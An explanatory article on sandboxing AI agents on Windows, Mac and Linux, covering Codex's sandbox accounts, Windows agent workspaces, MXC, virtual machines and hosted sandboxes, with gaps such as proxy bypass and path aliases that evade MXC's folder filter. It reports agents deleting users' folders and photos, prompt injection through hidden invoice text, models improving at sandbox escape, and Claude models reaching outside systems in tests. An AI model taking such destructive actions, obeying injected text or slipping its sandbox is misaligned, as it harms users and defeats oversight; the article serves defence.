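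Wiesen's team considered three existing Windows tools. AppContainer suits apps whose needs are known in advance, but a coding agent may run almost any program. Windows Sandbox, a disposable virtual machine, would have cut Codex off from the developer's actual project and tools, and Windows Home doesn't include it. The third tool gives files and programs a trust level. Marking the project folder as low-trust would have let Codex and every other low-trust program on the computer write there.

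The team's first version ran commands under the user's own account with a restricted access token. With such a token, Windows allows a write only if both the account and at least one identifier on a short extra list in the token have permission. The team created an identifier for that list and gave it write access to the project folder, except for subfolders such as `.git`. That exception matters because `.git` can hold scripts that Git, the version-control program, runs automatically, so a script planted there would later run under the developer's account.

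This worked for files but not for the network. Without administrator rights, the team could only change settings that programs can ignore, such as the web proxy address, which it set to one that didn't work. A program that opened its own connection bypassed the proxy. Windows Firewall could have blocked that connection, but its rules can't target an invented identifier in a token. A rule against `codex.exe` would have missed the Git and Python programs that Codex starts, and a rule against the user would have cut off the developer as well.

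The current version therefore creates two ordinary local accounts, `CodexSandboxOffline` and `CodexSandboxOnline`. The firewall blocks all outgoing traffic from the first but not from the second. Commands run under one of these accounts, still with the restricted token. An administrator has to approve the setup once, and Codex encrypts the accounts' passwords and stores them where the accounts can't read them.

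Windows doesn't normally let one user read another's profile, the folder that holds a person's documents and settings. Maria's setup blocks such access on purpose, but for OpenAI's new sandbox accounts the restriction made simple commands fail, so OpenAI gave them read access to the real user's profile. The separate accounts thus protected the developer's files from changes but did little to keep them secret.

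OpenAI has since narrowed that access. A February 2026 code change, *don't grant sandbox read access to ~/.ssh and a few other dirs*, excluded ten folders that often hold keys and passwords, including `.ssh` and `.aws`. The stated reason is that OpenSSH, a program for logging in to other computers, reports a problem when other users can read its keys. According to efrazer-oai's *Filter Windows sandbox roots from SSH config dependencies*, Codex later stopped granting access to the profile as a whole, and it now also excludes key files that the user's SSH settings place elsewhere.

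Some gaps depend on the individual computer. OpenAI's setup guide, *Windows*, says that Codex may warn about folders writable by "Everyone", a built-in group. Such folders pass both checks because, according to Wiesen's description of the token, "Everyone" is on the extra list. Company laptops may also block new local accounts, in which case Codex falls back on the older version, which has weaker network control. Both versions run commands on a private desktop, so the commands can't send messages to the windows on the user's screen.

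None of this limits what Codex clicks on in the user's own apps. Vaughan gives the example of an agent that clicks through a form in a browser and then runs a software test. The test could run as `CodexSandboxOffline`, without internet access, while the browser still runs under the user's account.

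## How do Windows agent accounts and agent workspaces work?

With agent workspaces in Windows 11, people don't have to set up an agent's account and desktop by hand. Microsoft announced the feature on 16 October 2025 together with Copilot Actions, an agent that clicks, types and scrolls in a person's apps. A month later, Microsoft began releasing both to members of the Windows Insider programme, who test early versions of Windows. In June 2026, Microsoft added a tool for developers, Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC), which can also run an agent's programs under a separate account in a separate session.

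### A second user on the same computer

Agent accounts and workspaces are off by default. An administrator has to turn them on, and the setting then applies to everyone who uses the computer. According to Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025), the setting only allows Windows to create accounts and workspaces for agents such as Copilot Actions, and has no AI of its own.

Suppose Maria turns the feature on and asks Copilot Actions to copy the totals from her invoices into a spreadsheet. Windows creates a standard account (one without administrator rights) for the agent and starts a separate session for it. The agent opens the spreadsheet program on its own desktop while Maria keeps working on hers. Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025) explains that programs opened by the agent run under the agent account, which distinguishes the agent's work from Maria's. She can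 watch its progress and take over at any time, and it may ask for her approval before a sensitive step.

Windows creates the account and the session together, which avoids the mismatch Chang ran into on the Mac. The agent clicks on its own desktop and has only limited access to what happens on Maria's.

Windows treats the agent much like a second person who has logged in. If Maria shuts down the computer during a task, she may see a warning that someone else is still using it and could lose unsaved work. Microsoft lists this as a known issue and says the computer won't sleep while a Copilot conversation is active. For common tasks, a session uses the computer's memory and processor more efficiently than a full virtual machine does.

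### Which files and apps the agent can use

The agent account has limited access to Maria's profile, `C:\Users\Maria`, except for six folders: Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos. In the first version, once the feature was on, Windows gave an agent read and write access to these folders whenever it needed them. Users could limit this access only by turning the feature off for every agent.

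By December 2025, newer preview versions of Windows let Maria control access to the six folders separately for each agent. Windows prompts her for consent when an agent requests files in those folders. On that agent's settings page, she can choose "Allow always", "Ask every time" or "Never allow".

This is a clear improvement, but each choice still covers all six folders, and many people keep most of their private files there. If Maria's tax return is in Documents next to her invoices, an agent she allows to read the invoices can also read and change the tax return. Under Microsoft's own principles, an agent's privileges should be "granular, specific and time bound". Maria can get closer to that by refusing access to the six folders and sharing a single folder with the agent account, as she would with a relative who has an account on the computer.

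The agent needs no consent to open any folder that is open to all authenticated users, a Windows group that includes every account that has signed in. Microsoft gives the public user profile as an example. Folders created directly on the C: drive are often open too, because they inherit loose permissions from the drive, so Maria should check the permissions on such folders before she turns the feature on.

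Similarly, an agent can use any app installed for all users, unless Maria reinstalls the app only for particular accounts. If the whole household has a spreadsheet program, the agent can use it right away, but it may also have access to programs unrelated to its task.

Microsoft also requires agents that integrate with Windows to carry a digital signature from a trusted source, so it can block any that turn out to be malicious or badly made. A signature shows who published the agent but doesn't stop prompt injection, which Microsoft warns could lead an agent to leak data or install malware. The workspace limits what a misled agent can reach, but if Maria has shared her Documents folder, the agent can still reach everything in it.

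### Connectors share one consent

An agent can use a connector instead of clicking through an app. A connector is a program that offers an app's functions or data directly to agents through a standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). With a calendar connector, for example, an agent could add a meeting without opening the calendar's window. Microsoft also calls connectors MCP servers. Windows keeps a registry of the connectors on a computer and, by default, runs them in a separate session under an agent account.

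According to Microsoft's developer guide, a contained connector can't use Maria's settings or saved credentials, or see the apps and windows she has open, and it needs permission to read her files. But it can connect to the internet, keep its own files and run other programs in the agent's session.

File permission belongs to the host app, the program Maria uses directly, which passes her requests to the connectors. Suppose one connector reads invoices and another looks up exchange rates. If Maria grants the invoice connector's request for access to her files, the exchange-rate connector can read them too, even though it never requested access and she may not know it exists. It can also connect to the internet, so if it were malicious, it could upload her tax return.

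Microsoft states this rule in the guide, so it's part of the design. The rule weakens the claim that each agent has its own permissions, because one agent may include connectors from several publishers. Maria can reduce the risk by using separate host apps for connectors that need her files and connectors she has little reason to trust.

Containment also requires the developer to ship the connector as an ordinary Windows program (an `.exe` file) in a package that gives it an identity Windows can verify. Connectors packaged as MCP bundles can't run in the separate session. For testing, a user can turn on the "Reduce protections for agent connectors" setting, which lets these bundles run with more access and privileges. A user who turns it on to get one bundle working and forgets to turn it off loses much of the protection.

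### An MXC session, step by step

MXC does a similar job for developers who want to contain their own agents. A developer writes a policy that lists the files, network destinations and parts of the user interface that a program may use. MXC enforces the policy with one of several kinds of isolation. Session isolation is the closest to an agent workspace, because it runs the program as a different user.

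Holmwood (2026), in *MXC Internals*, traced such a session through the source code that Microsoft published in June 2026. It runs in this order:

1. MXC registers the developer's app with Windows. Registering the same app again does no harm.
2. Windows creates a new agent user and chooses its account name.
3. MXC asks Windows to share the folders that the app requested with this user.
4. Windows starts the session.
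5. Windows runs the program as the agent user. MXC passes text input and output between the two sessions and waits for the program to finish.
6. Windows stops the session.
7. Windows removes the agent user. MXC leaves the app registered, because the app may have other sessions running.

The new agent user has its own SID, so by default it can't access anything Windows reserves for Maria's account. It can't open her profile, including the data her browser has saved there, or read her part of the registry, the database where Windows and many apps keep their settings. It also can't start programs as her, because it lacks her access token.

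Windows also keeps the agent from reading secrets that Maria's programs have protected with DPAPI, a feature that encrypts passwords and keys so that normally only the account that stored them can decrypt them. If the agent copied a file of her encrypted passwords, it would still have trouble reading them.

Holmwood couldn't tell from the code what else the agent user can access, because a part of Windows that Microsoft had not yet released sets the account's privileges. The account might be an ordinary one that can open everything available to all authenticated users, or it might have tighter limits.

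### Why sharing a top-level folder gives away too much

In the third step, Windows adds an entry for the agent's SID to the permission list of each shared folder. Every file and folder inside a shared folder inherits that entry. If a developer wants the agent to work in `C:\Projects\Site` but shares `C:\`, the entry spreads across the whole drive, including Maria's profile and every other user's. The agent's separate account then has permission to open the files it was supposed to be kept away from.

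A comment in Microsoft's code describes this result as "catastrophic" for a few folders. As an emergency measure, the developers added a filter that drops any request to share the top level of a drive, the Windows folder, the folder that contains all user profiles, or the main folders for programs and their data. They called for a proper fix in Windows and planned to delete the filter afterwards.

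The filter compares the text of folder names, so a different name for the same folder can get past it. The comment's examples are `PROGRA~1`, an old abbreviation for Program Files, and links that lead to a blocked folder. The filter drops requests silently, so a developer may not understand why the agent can't open its files.

Maria's profile isn't on Holmwood's list of blocked paths either. The filter stops an app from sharing `C:\Users` but apparently not `C:\Users\Maria`. Sharing her profile would expose most of the files that session isolation normally protects, including any unencrypted keys in it. DPAPI would still protect some of her passwords. Developers should share only the folder that a task needs.

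### Process isolation stays in the user's session

MXC's default on Windows is process isolation, which runs a program in the user's own session with much less access than the user has. Microsoft recommends it for model-written code because it starts quickly and works close to the developer's files. Microsoft reserves separate sessions for programs that run for a long time or need their own desktop.

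The usual method is AppContainer, which OpenAI had rejected for Codex. A program in an AppContainer starts with almost no access, and the developer's policy adds what it needs. As Holmwood describes, MXC first creates the container's identity, then starts the program paused and lets it run only once the restrictions are in place.

MXC also starts the program with a fresh set of environment variables, the named values that a program normally inherits from whatever started it. Developers often store API keys in them. Firewall rules are easier than they were for Wiesen's team at OpenAI, because Windows Firewall accepts rules for an AppContainer's identity. MXC can therefore block a script's network traffic without affecting Maria's browser.

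On some versions of Windows, MXC has to enforce its file rules by adding temporary entries to the permission lists of the user's real files. It keeps a record of these changes so it can undo them even if the program crashes. Newer versions of Windows can build the whole container in one step.

A developer could use the request below to let a script add up Maria's invoices. It follows the format in CodeReport Global's *Microsoft MXC 1.0* (2026), a guide to the current version:

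```
await run({
  command: 'node C:\\Invoices\\total.js',
  filesystem: { readonlyPaths: ['C:\\Invoices'] },
  network: { egress: { default: 'deny' } },
  timeoutMs: 30_000,
});
```

The script can read the invoices but can't change them or connect to the internet, and MXC stops it after 30 seconds. A hidden instruction in an invoice might still make the script report the wrong total, but it couldn't make the script upload the folder.

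Process isolation is a poor fit for a computer-use agent. By default, MXC blocks access to the clipboard and stops the program from sending clicks and keystrokes to other windows. A computer-use agent needs those abilities. If the developer allows them, the agent can control programs on Maria's desktop, which run outside the container with all her permissions.

A container also restricts only what the developer puts into it. In Microsoft's example of a coding agent in the user's session, only the agent's tools and the code it writes run in containers. Microsoft says that developers can choose to contain the entire agent.

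| | Agent workspace | MXC session isolation | MXC process isolation |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Account | Agent account | New agent user | User's account, with restrictions |
| Session | Separate | Separate | The user's own |
| Desktop | The agent's own | None in the first release | The user's, with access blocked by default |
| Access to personal files | Six folders, with the user's consent | Folders that the app shares | Paths listed in the policy |
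| Main use | Agents that click and type, and connectors | Long-running programs | Code written by a model |

### Can users rely on the boundary?

In October 2025, Microsoft said that the agent workspace relies on "recognized security boundaries" that it would defend under its usual rules for security updates. In effect, Microsoft promised to treat any way through those boundaries as a security flaw and fix it. The statement is plausible because Windows has long used separate accounts and sessions to separate users on shared computers.

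Eight months later, Microsoft published the preview of MXC with a warning that "no MXC profiles should be treated as security boundaries currently". Microsoft said some of the policies MXC generated were too permissive and that it would fix them before the general release. The preview also couldn't yet enforce a list of forbidden folders on Windows.

The two statements are compatible because the first is about the accounts and sessions that Windows provides, and the second is about the software that sets them up for a particular program. That software can fail even when the accounts and sessions work. In the problem with top-level folders, for example, Windows enforces the permissions correctly, but MXC has requested far too many. Anyone who uses a Windows agent account needs both parts to work.

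Microsoft released MXC for general use on 7 October 2026. *Microsoft eXecution Container (MXC)* (2026), a page of public notes on the project, records that the warning had disappeared from the project's front page the day before, with no change to any of the kinds of isolation. The warning's removal alone is therefore not evidence that the containers became stronger that week.

But MXC had improved during the preview. According to the same notes, process isolation on Windows can now enforce a list of forbidden folders. On Linux and macOS, a program could previously ignore the proxy that was supposed to filter its traffic, but now doing so leaves it without network access. The notes still recommend treating MXC as protection against accidents, not determined attackers. CodeReport Global also points out that a general release is not an independent security certification.

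Process isolation was already stable on Windows during the preview, and it now requires Windows 11 version 24H2 or later. Session isolation was experimental in June and available to developers only on an Insider version of Windows. A later Microsoft preview page still listed the Insider requirement. In October, CodeReport Global and Spcnet.it's *Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC)* (2026) both included sessions among the available kinds of isolation and marked only micro-VMs (small, fast virtual machines) as experimental. This suggests that Microsoft now supports session isolation for general use, although neither source gives the required version of Windows.

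For a computer-use agent, it matters even more whether an MXC session has a desktop. In June, Microsoft said that the first release would support only non-interactive sessions, which run programs in the background without a screen for an agent to click on, and that it planned to add more later. It's unclear whether the October release did. Spcnet.it writes that clipboard and display rules matter most for agents in an isolated Windows session, which suggests that these sessions have a usable desktop. A developer who needs one should test for it before relying on MXC. The agent workspace had a desktop from the start, but at the end of 2025 it was still an experimental feature for Windows Insiders.

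### Rules for company computers

If each developer writes the policy for their own agent, a company has to trust every developer. To address this, Microsoft said in June that companies would be able to use Intune, its service for managing an organisation's computers, to require MXC isolation and set rules for files. *Microsoft's AI-Powered Windows Strategy* (Millward, 2026) reported that these policies were still due "soon" when MXC came out in October. By 20 November, *MXC Containment Policies To Control AI Agent Permissions And Access* (Nair, 2026) was describing them as a new Intune feature.

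The policies that Millward describes cover process isolation on Windows 11 but not session isolation, which best suits a computer-use agent. They also apply only to agents that use MXC. If Maria's employer sets a strict policy and she installs an agent that runs directly under her account, the policy won't apply to that agent because it doesn't run in an MXC container. The company would need the separate controls that find and restrict agents on its computers.

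The effect of MXC-based rules will therefore depend on how many agents adopt MXC. Spcnet.it lists GitHub Copilot, Codex, Replit and LM Studio as already supporting it, and Claude Code and Manus as due to follow. Codex's support is less certain, because *Microsoft eXecution Container (MXC)* found nothing in the project's code or documents to confirm that Codex uses MXC on Windows.

Windows can also link a session to an Entra identity instead of a purely local one. The agent would then appear under the same identity in the company's records wherever it worked.

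### What critics object to

Two days after the October release, programmers discussed MXC on the technology forum Hacker News. The harshest criticism was of the code's quality. One commenter said the documentation read as if someone had told a language model to make everything work at all costs. The commenter had almost no confidence in the result. Another claimed to have escaped from the sandbox but gave no evidence when asked.

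These comments are weak evidence of a flaw, but they show why outsiders want an independent test. Microsoft has made such a test easier by publishing the source code and inviting security researchers to examine it. During the preview, however, part of session isolation was in a Windows component that Holmwood couldn't inspect.

Willison raised the more specific problem that a single policy can be only as strict as the isolation method that enforces it. On a Mac, MXC can't enforce a list of permitted websites by itself. According to Microsoft's documentation, the Mac's built-in sandbox has no such function, so Microsoft advises developers to put the list in a proxy. Willison pointed out that Anthropic's sandbox software uses the same Mac functions and does support such lists. His objection matters less to someone who uses only Windows, but a developer who writes one policy for several systems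 has to test it on each.

Other commenters worried about how people would write good policies. If a policy is too strict, the agent can't do its work, and users get tired of approving exceptions. MXC has an audit mode that runs a program, records what it uses and creates a policy from the record. But it turns the sandbox off during that run, so it's safe only with programs the developer already trusts. It also suits predictable programs better than agents, which may need different files for every task.

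Forum users also asked how controls on a local program would carry over to online services. According to CodeReport Global, they don't, so developers have to limit an agent's access to those services separately. Microsoft's announcement of MXC's general release, *Microsoft Execution Containers* (2026), treats containment as only one of three requirements, along with a separate identity for the agent and tools for administrators.

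In the same announcement, the main argument for containment is that an agent can't be trusted to set its own limits. In its example, a coding agent updating a website needs to change the site's files and read the server's configuration. The agent might decide that changing the configuration is the quickest way to finish, which could be reasonable from its point of view but still break the site. With MXC, the developer makes the configuration read-only in a policy the agent can't edit, so any attempt to change it fails.

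This argument assumes that the agent can't escape the container. In June, Microsoft cited research showing that language models are getting better at escaping from sandboxes. It proposed micro-VMs for riskier work, such as running unknown code or handling sensitive data.

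## What does a virtual machine or cloud computer add?

A virtual machine gives an agent its own computer, with a separate disk and kernel. Companies that sell computer-use models recommend this kind of isolation to developers. In its guide, Anthropic advises them to run the agent in a dedicated virtual machine or container with minimal privileges, keep sensitive data such as login details away from the model, and limit internet access to a list of approved sites. It also recommends having a person confirm any action with real consequences, such as a payment.

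OpenAI gives much the same advice for its computer-use tool. It advises developers to use a fresh browser profile or an isolated desktop, limit network access, and keep credentials out of web pages and screenshots. In its setup recipes, OpenAI suggests a browser for web applications and a virtual machine for ordinary desktop programs.

Both companies also let agents work on the customer's real desktop, probably because the audience is different. A programmer building a service can choose which machine the agent uses, while a customer like Maria wants help in the programs she already has open.

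### A separate disk and a separate kernel

Suppose Maria creates a virtual machine on her Ubuntu laptop for the invoice agent. The hypervisor gives it some of the laptop's memory and processor time, along with a virtual disk, which is usually one large file on the real disk. With a separate account, Maria had to find every folder whose permissions were too loose. In the virtual machine, the agent has no path to a folder she forgot on her second disk. The virtual machine also has its own process list, clipboard and `localhost`.

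Because a virtual machine has its own kernel, an agent with administrator rights inside it controls only the guest. It can safely install a missing program without asking Maria, whereas adding the agent to the `sudo` group under a separate account removed the protection that account gave. A flaw in the hypervisor can occasionally let a program in the guest reach the host, so the host needs its security updates too.

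Maria can also take a snapshot, a record of the guest's disk at one moment, and go back to it later. If she takes one after installing her spreadsheet program and the agent then deletes its home folder, as Codex deleted Shumer's, she loses only the work done since the snapshot. Going back to a snapshot can't take back an email the agent has sent. And if she takes the snapshot after the agent has followed a hidden instruction to install a harmful program, restoring the snapshot brings the program back.

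She can avoid that by deleting the machine after each task and starting the next one from a clean copy. But she has to copy the results out first, and a copied spreadsheet with a harmful macro is as dangerous on her desktop as one from a shared folder. *Coding Agents in KVM* (Nagashima, 2026) adds that deleting a machine doesn't cancel any login token stolen from it.

### Why a container is weaker

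On Linux, features called namespaces give the processes in a container their own view of the files, running programs and network. This hides more than a separate account does, since an agent in a container can't list Maria's running programs. A filter called seccomp also limits what the processes can ask the kernel to do.

But the agent still shares the kernel that runs her whole laptop, and that kernel handles every request to open a file or send data. In a virtual machine, the guest's kernel handles those requests, and the host deals mainly with a smaller set of virtual devices, such as a disk and a network card.

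Prasakis (2026), in *SideKernel*, agrees with Microsoft that containers isolate less well than virtual machines, but finds it harder to compare virtual machines with some other tools that use the host's kernel. The Mac's built-in sandbox, for example, enforces a policy from inside the kernel, so how it compares with a virtual machine depends on which attacks the user wants to stop.

How well a container isolates an agent also depends on the computer. Linux containers need a Linux kernel, so on a Mac, Docker Desktop and similar programs run them inside a Linux virtual machine. A flaw in that kernel exposes the virtual machine before it exposes the Mac. On Maria's Ubuntu laptop, a container normally uses the laptop's own kernel.

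Developers can strengthen a container with software such as gVisor, which handles most of the container's kernel requests itself, so few reach the real kernel. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes how the company's chat product runs Claude's code on Anthropic's servers, in a container protected by gVisor.

OpenAI's container recipe relies on strict settings instead. It starts a small Linux desktop with Firefox under an ordinary user account, and the container can't reach the internet, the host's network or other containers. OpenAI tells developers not to share personal files, credentials or the Docker socket with the container. It intends the recipe for experiments on a computer they trust. For tasks that need the internet, OpenAI advises using a virtual machine or network rules that allow only the sites the task requires.

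Nagashima compares these options for agents on Linux:

| Arrangement | What separates the agent from the user's data | What the agent can administer | Main drawback |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Separate physical machine | Separate hardware | The whole machine | Takes up a spare computer |
| Separate Linux account | File permissions on a shared kernel | Only its own account | Someone else has to make system changes |
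| Container | Features of a shared kernel | The container, with reduced powers | Setup mistakes can expose the host |
| Virtual machine | Separate kernel and virtual hardware | The whole guest | Memory, start-up time and upkeep |

Nagashima doesn't mean the table as a security ranking. A separate physical machine has no hypervisor to escape from, but it doesn't protect a mailbox that the agent can log in to, as Yue found with the Mac Mini.

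### KVM-Agent and SideKernel

KVM-Agent, an open-source program by Nagashima, a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, sets up virtual machines for coding agents on an Ubuntu computer. It uses KVM, the virtualization software built into Linux. The setup script checks the Ubuntu download against the publisher's signed checksums, creates the virtual machine, and installs a desktop and several agents, including Codex and Claude Code. The agent can use `sudo` without a password inside the virtual machine. The user keeps a recovery key on the host computer to get back into the virtual machine if the agent breaks something.

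Nagashima recommends at least one machine for each project, so that an agent under an attacker's control can reach only that project's files. KVM-Agent doesn't share the host's folders or Docker socket with the guest, and the passwords for the user's main online accounts stay on the host. The guest does hold the tokens the agent needs, and an attacker who takes over the guest can steal them. Nagashima designed KVM-Agent for agents that type commands, but the guest has a full desktop, so a computer-use agent could work there too.

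The evidence for this design is mostly reasoning and experience. Nagashima's small team has used KVM-Agent in four projects and found the upkeep manageable. The team has not yet measured the setup effort or tested how well the controls work when an attacker has full control of the guest.

SideKernel does a similar job for Claude Code on a Mac, using a micro-VM with a minimal Linux kernel. When a developer types `sidekernel` in a project folder, the software starts a new VM through Apple's virtualization framework and shares that folder with it. Claude Code sends its requests to the model through a small program on the Mac, which adds the login credentials so the VM doesn't have to store them.

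The guest disappears when the session ends, but if the developer has typed `save`, SideKernel keeps the installed programs and settings in a separate layer over the unchanged base system, and later guests start with them. The agent can request a file from outside the project, but the developer must approve the request on the Mac, outside the guest. A switch cuts off all internet access except the connection to Anthropic's model.

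Prasakis compared SideKernel with four similar tools on 23 yes-or-no tests of convenience, such as whether an image copied on the Mac can be pasted into a Claude session in the guest. SideKernel and Docker Sandboxes each passed 19, and the other three passed 12. Prasakis wrote both SideKernel and the tests, so the results are probably biased in its favour. The comparison didn't measure start-up time, memory use or speed, and SideKernel hasn't had a formal security review.

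SideKernel offers a command line but no desktop, and its Linux guest can't run Mac programs. A computer-use agent that has to use Mac programs needs a full macOS guest. Cua, a tool on Prasakis's list, starts macOS guests, but Prasakis calls it heavy.

### Claude Cowork's virtual machine

Anthropic built a virtual machine into Claude Cowork because most office workers can't judge whether a shell command is safe. In Claude Code, users had approved about 93% of permission prompts and paid less attention as the prompts added up, so Anthropic's engineers also wanted a limit that didn't depend on users' attention.

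In the first version, Claude did all its work inside a Linux guest on the customer's computer. The only host folders the guest could open were the one the customer chose and Claude's settings folder. The customer's credentials stayed in the host's password store, and the guest received a limited token for each session. According to Pluto Security's *Inside Claude Cowork*, the guest on a Mac had four processor cores, 4 GB of memory and a 10 GB disk image.

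In this version, Cowork stopped working altogether whenever the guest failed to start. Anthropic therefore moved the agent loop, the program that passes requests and actions between Claude and the computer, to the host. Only the code that Claude writes still ran in the guest. Anthropic says the change made little difference to security, because the guest still controls which files and sites that code can reach.

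That is a fair description of the code, but Claude's own tools for reading and writing files now also run on the host, so the hypervisor no longer limits them. Anthropic's software checks what they do. Pirch and colleagues criticised other assistants for relying on this kind of check.

According to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview*, Cowork sessions now run by default in a sandbox on the company's servers, and Anthropic destroys the sandbox when the session ends. Customers on individual plans can't change this, and only tasks they started on their own computers before 6 October 2026 can continue there. The government version still runs Claude's code in a local virtual machine, according to Anthropic's documentation.

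None of these versions confines Claude's computer use, which acts on Maria's real desktop even if the rest of the session runs in the cloud. Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely* warns that computer use can reach files outside the folders she has connected. Cowork normally asks before it permanently deletes a file, but that protection doesn't cover computer use. A virtual machine confines a computer-use agent only if the desktop the agent clicks on is inside the machine.

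### Shared folders, clipboards and networks

An empty guest is of little use to Maria, so she has to connect it to something, and each connection weakens the boundary.

When an agent works in a shared folder, its changes reach the user's real files at once. In February 2026, Claude deleted Davidov's family photos while Cowork was running its code in a virtual machine. The virtual machine didn't protect the photos because Claude had write access to the folder. Cowork can share a folder as read-only, as writable, or as writable without deletion. The last setting should block a delete command like the one that removed the photos, but the agent can still ruin a file by overwriting its contents.

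SideKernel gives the agent full access to the project folder, and Prasakis accepts that the agent could destroy everything there. KVM-Agent avoids shared folders. Any results the user fetches from the agent go into a quarantine folder on the host for checking.

Sharing the clipboard with the virtual machine can again expose a password that Maria copies, but Nagashima leaves sharing on because it's convenient for moving a login link from the guest to the host's browser.

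The network is harder to close off, because most agents need to reach at least the model. A guest can often reach the home network too, so Maria's agent might find a storage drive with no password. KVM-Agent's guest has a firewall that blocks private addresses, but an agent with administrator rights can turn it off. Rules that the agent must not be able to bypass have to run outside the guest. Anthropic does this in its cloud sandboxes, where all traffic goes through a proxy that the agent can't change. Even so, a list of approved sites doesn't guarantee that data stays inside the guest. An outside report showed that files could leave Cowork's local guest through an approved address.

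Connections from the host to the guest also carry some risk. If the agent starts a web server in SideKernel's guest, the server automatically becomes available at the Mac's `localhost`. This helps the user preview a website, but it would also let a hostile agent serve the user a fake page. In OpenAI's practice desktop, the user watches the agent through a page that has no password, so other people with accounts on the same computer can open it too.

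### Windows Sandbox

Windows Sandbox, the disposable virtual machine that OpenAI rejected for Codex, comes with the Pro, Enterprise and Education editions of Windows. It opens a clean copy of Windows in a window and deletes everything inside when the user closes it. A settings file controls what it shares with the host. Maria could save this one as `invoices.wsb` and open it with a double-click:

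```
<Configuration>
  <ClipboardRedirection>Disable</ClipboardRedirection>
  <MemoryInMB>4096</MemoryInMB>
  <MappedFolders>
    <MappedFolder>
      <HostFolder>C:\Invoices</HostFolder>
      <SandboxFolder>C:\Invoices</SandboxFolder>
      <ReadOnly>true</ReadOnly>
    </MappedFolder>
    <MappedFolder>
      <HostFolder>C:\Results</HostFolder>
      <SandboxFolder>C:\Results</SandboxFolder>
      <ReadOnly>false</ReadOnly>
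    </MappedFolder>
  </MappedFolders>
</Configuration>
```

The agent can read the invoices but not change them, and only the work it saves in `Results` survives. The first setting turns off the clipboard, which Windows Sandbox otherwise shares with the host. The network stays on because the agent must reach its model. Windows Sandbox can only turn the network on or off, so Maria would need a separate firewall or proxy to limit the agent to certain sites.

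The program that takes screenshots and clicks has to run inside the sandbox. If Maria starts it on her own desktop and tells it to work in the Sandbox window, it can also see and click on everything around that window.

Windows Sandbox starts clean each session, so she has to install the agent and a spreadsheet program every time, or write a script that does it. It therefore suits an occasional task with suspicious files better than daily work.

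### Renting a computer for the agent

A hosted computer moves the agent off Maria's hardware altogether. The agent can keep working after she closes her laptop, and if it fills the disk or crashes the system, her own computer isn't affected. But she has to send her files to the provider and trust it to keep its customers' machines apart.

Microsoft has rented cloud PCs to companies through Windows 365 since 2021, and it announced a version for agents at its Ignite conference in November 2025. Neowin's *Microsoft announces a new version of Windows 365 Cloud PCs* (2025) gives the example of an agent that needs an old business program that runs only on Windows. The agent can start a session on a cloud PC to use it.

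Microsoft announced more features for agents in June 2026. According to *Made for developers and agents, Windows 365 at Build 2026* (Chopra, 2026), customers were already using agents and wanted to run them under the same security, identity and policy rules they trusted elsewhere. Running agents under company rules is an advantage over using a virtual machine that an employee sets up privately, which the company may not know about. But if the company connects the cloud PC to its internal network, a misled agent may be able to reach other computers on that network.

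OpenAI offers hosted computers to developers. Xu, Zhang and Arunachalam (2026) explain in *From model to agent* that a model working on a long task needs somewhere to store intermediate files and a way to reach the network. With OpenAI's Agents API, a developer's application sends a task to OpenAI, which runs the agent loop. According to OpenAI, the loop sends each action to a sandbox and gets the result back. Developers can use OpenAI's sandbox or provide their own.

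For web tasks, OpenAI also hosts a browser that the agent can operate. Developers who need a complete desktop can connect one from another company, such as E2B or Daytona. They then need to check both companies' data policies, because OpenAI receives the screenshots and the other company hosts the desktop. OpenAI tells them to set a time limit and close every session, even after a failed run. A forgotten session could keep adding to the bill and might still be logged in to any account the agent used.

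Anthropic's cloud sessions for Cowork run in a hosted sandbox with a link back to the customer's computer. The sandbox can't reach private network addresses, and the tokens it holds expire within hours. When Claude needs a local file, it sends a request through the desktop app, which allows access only to connected folders. The link stops working when the app is offline. The contents of any file Claude opens this way go to Anthropic's servers, which may rule out the service for some confidential work.

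### What isolation costs

The main drawback of a local virtual machine is its memory use. A guest with 4 GB, like Cowork's on a Mac, can take up half the memory of an 8 GB laptop while it runs. For Windows Sandbox, Microsoft requires a computer with at least 4 GB and recommends 8 GB. Running a separate guest for each project, as Nagashima recommends, multiplies the memory use if several run at once.

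The loss of speed is usually smaller. Nagashima cites one study in which a KVM guest compiled the Linux kernel at 95.9% of the speed of the bare hardware. At that rate, an hour's work would take about two and a half minutes longer. Another study found 6% overhead on a set of heavy calculations. Neither study tested KVM-Agent or a graphical desktop, so these figures are only a rough guide to how much speed a computer-use agent would lose.

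Start-up time depends on how much the guest has to load. Firecracker, the micro-VM software behind some of Amazon's cloud services, could start running code in a guest in less than an eighth of a second, its developers reported in 2020. A guest with a full desktop takes longer because it has to start an ordinary operating system. Anthropic lists a full boot as a drawback of Cowork's local design, whereas Claude Code's sandbox on the host adds little delay.

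KVM-Agent is free, and Windows Sandbox costs nothing extra on the Windows editions that include it. Hosted computers usually cost money while they run. For a hosted sandbox, OpenAI charges its standard container rates in addition to the price of the model. It also bills every screenshot as image input to the model, whichever machine the agent uses.

Companies also lose some ability to monitor the agent. Their security software can watch programs on an employee's computer but can't look inside Cowork's virtual machine or a cloud session. Administrators can instead collect event logs from Anthropic's software, but Anthropic admits that this is not the same as live monitoring for the local virtual machine.

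For many people, the biggest drawback may be the time setup takes. Prasakis surveyed 80 people, 68 of whom used coding agents. Of these agent users, 26 were running their agents in some kind of isolation, 7 had stopped doing so and 35 had never tried. The survey was informal, and a third of the agent users worked in security, so Prasakis thinks the share of developers in general who isolate their agents is probably much lower.

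Among the 33 people who had used isolation, 8 complained about having to set up their tools, settings and logins again, and 8 complained about trouble with network connections. Seven found it hard or slow to share files, and only 4 said that isolation was slow or slowed down their computer. Six of the 7 people who had given up isolation said the security benefit wasn't worth the effort. Among the 35 who had never tried it, 21 said they had never considered it.

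## What harm can an isolated agent still do?

Isolation limits what an agent can reach, but it doesn't change how the agent interprets what it reads. If one of Maria's invoices contains a hidden instruction, a model in a virtual machine may follow it just as readily as it would on her desktop. Pirch and colleagues concluded that established operating-system techniques could fix many of the weaknesses in the assistants they examined, but that some of what these agents do remains insecure by design.

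An agent can also make mistakes without anyone misleading it, as Codex did when it deleted its users' home folders. A boundary limits the damage only if it is actually in place. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models got into other organisations' real systems during security tests, because a misconfigured network gave them internet access they had been told they didn't have.

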